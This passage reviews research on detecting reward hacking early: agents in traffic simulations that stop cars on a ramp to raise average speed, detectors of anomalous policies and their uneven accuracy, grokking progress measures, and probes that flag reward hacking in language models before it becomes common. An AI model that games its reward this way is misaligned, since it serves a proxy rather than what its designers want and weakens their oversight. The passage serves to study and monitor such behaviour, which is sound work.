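Researchers later began to ask whether they could catch a harmful change in behaviour. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt studied reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the reward it trains on (the proxy) but badly on what the designer wanted (the true reward). They tested nine flawed proxies across four simulated environments: traffic, a COVID outbreak, blood glucose control and an Atari game. With five of the proxies, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable. In four of those cases, it fell abruptly and the agents' behaviour changed qualitatively, which they called a phase transition.

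In one traffic simulation, the designer wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge their cars onto the highway while slowing the other traffic only slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. Most of the cars were already on the highway, so this raised the average speed. But the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

Pan and colleagues write that there is "little prior warning" of such transitions, but their evidence comes mainly from comparing separate agents of different sizes. They found a sharp change somewhere along the range of sizes, which doesn't show that a single agent changes abruptly as it trains. They varied the length of training only in the Atari game, where the true and proxy rewards rose together at first, and then the true reward fell while the proxy kept rising.

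Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between the proxy and the true reward from game to game, both at the end of training and when it was less than 1 percent complete. In most cases the correlation was clearly positive, even where the agents went on to exploit the proxy, so this obvious check would have given false reassurance.

The researchers also tested detectors. Each one starts with a trusted policy, a fairly small network whose behaviour people have judged acceptable. It runs an unknown policy and repeatedly compares the probabilities that the two networks give to each action in the same situation. One way to compare them is the Hellinger distance. If p and q are the two probabilities of an action, this is

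½ · (sum over all actions of (√p − √q)²)

One measure of how much the policies differ is 0 if they choose actions with the same probabilities and 1 if they never choose the same action. Another, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is similar but based on logarithms. The detector uses either the mean or the range of these values over a run as the policy's anomaly score.

The table gives the chance that a detector scores a random problematic policy higher than a random acceptable one. Guessing would achieve 50 percent.

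| Task | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Merging traffic, one goal given too little weight | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, speed measured only near the merge | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic, speed instead of journey time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, one goal given too little weight | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
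| COVID, political cost ignored | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector did poorly on at least one task, and the best detector for one task was often among the worst for another. Someone who didn't know which problem to expect wouldn't have known which detector to use. The percentages are also rough. The bottleneck task has 9 problematic policies and 3 acceptable ones, which makes 27 pairs, so 88.9 percent means the detector ordered 24 pairs correctly.

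Even a perfect detector of this kind could not flag a behaviour before it appeared, because its output is based on what the policy already does. In hide-and-seek, it might have flagged surfing once seekers surfed regularly. It might equally have flagged ramp defence, which was just as different from earlier strategies.

### Measures inside a small network

The strongest published case of a leading measure comes from a network that does arithmetic. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add two numbers modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. They trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums. The network soon memorised these but failed on the rest. After around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), its accuracy on the remaining sums rose sharply to nearly 100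 percent. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

By taking the finished network apart, Nanda and colleagues found that it places each number on a circle and adds by rotating. For two numbers a and b, and each candidate answer c, it computes

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

for five values of k, the key frequencies, and adds up the results. Each cosine is 1 when c is the right answer. With only one frequency, some wrong answers would get 0.998, which is almost as good. A wrong answer can't do that well on all five, so the total singles out the right one.

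The researchers could then measure how much progress earlier versions of the network had made. Restricted loss is the network's error on the task when they keep only the key frequencies in its output. It falls as the rotation method starts to work. Excluded loss is the error on the training sums when they remove those frequencies. It rises as the network stops relying on memorised answers.

| Measure | What one must know to compute it | Epochs 1,400 to 9,400 | Epochs 9,400 to 14,000 |
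| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test loss | Nothing about the mechanism | Flat | Drops suddenly |
| Restricted loss | The key frequencies | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |
| Excluded loss | The key frequencies | Rises | Levels off |
| Concentration of the weights on few frequencies | That the network uses frequencies | – | Rises sharply |
| Sum of squared weights | Nothing about the mechanism | Falls smoothly | Falls sharply |

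Restricted and excluded loss changed during 8,000 epochs in which the network's results on new sums barely moved. This long lead is more than a correlation, because the two losses measure the method that later produces the jump in those results.

But nobody could have computed either one at epoch 5,000 without knowing the key frequencies, which the researchers took from the finished network. With 56 frequencies to choose from, there are about 3.8 million possible sets of five. Looking at the weights would have narrowed the choice, but the weights became sharply concentrated on a few frequencies only in the last stage, when the jump was already happening.

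The sum of squared weights can be computed without such knowledge, and it also began to fall early. It fell because the training method constantly pushes weights towards zero, and the rotation method needs smaller weights than memorizing does. An observer without that explanation would have known only that the weights were shrinking.

Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't have predicted when the jump would come. Their measures improved fairly smoothly, and they knew of no threshold at which the network's results had to change. They also warn that the analysis took a lot of manual work on a very small network trained on a single task.

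This limitation remains. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI systems, researchers still typically derive progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier versions. The review describes grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated this approach most completely.

The same approach might work for hide-and-seek. Researchers could find the parts of a network from late in training that handle surfing, then look for them in versions saved during the 270 million episodes before surfing appeared. If those parts formed gradually, measuring them could give early warning in a second run, as long as the second network learned to surf in a similar way.

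### Reward hacking in language models

Since then, much of the work on early warning has moved to language models trained by reinforcement learning. Researchers can plot how often a model exploits a flaw in its reward at each stage of training, much as OpenAI plotted locked boxes.

*SimHack* found that a model's hacking rate before training was a poor guide to when hacking would become dominant. A model that hacked more often at the start could take substantially longer to reach that point. Alarm thresholds may also not carry over between runs, because the onset of hacking for a single starting model varied a lot with the learning rate, the order of the training tasks and the number of attempts per task.

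*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a probe score that rose about 40 training steps before the hacking rate did. At each checkpoint (a saved version of the model), the researchers probed the model directly for three components of what they consider a learned precursor to hacking. The score is the rate at which all three appear together. An answer counts as a hack if it gets at least 0.8 from the reward used in training but less than 0.1 from the true one, and sustained hacking begins when the hacking rate reaches 25 percent.

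A lead like this might be no longer than the hacking rate itself would give. If hacking doubles every 10 steps, it goes from 1.6 percent to 25 percent in about 40 steps, so an alarm set at 1.6 percent would give the same warning without any probes. The researchers checked for this by grouping 200 checkpoints from before the onset by probe score and current hacking rate, then measuring how much the model hacked 20 steps later. Among checkpoints with equally little hacking, those with higher probe scores went on to hack more. The probes therefore added information that the hacking rate didn't contain, which nobody has shown for any of the hide-and-seek counts.

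This is the best evidence here that a measure can give warning before a behaviour becomes common, and it doesn't require examining the network's internals. But checkpoints from the same run tend to resemble each other, so 200 of them provide less evidence than 200 independent tests. The researchers also knew what kind of behaviour they were looking for. If OpenAI's team had been looking for surfing, it could have run a similar probe by placing a seeker on top of a loose box near a fort and recording whether it rode the box in.
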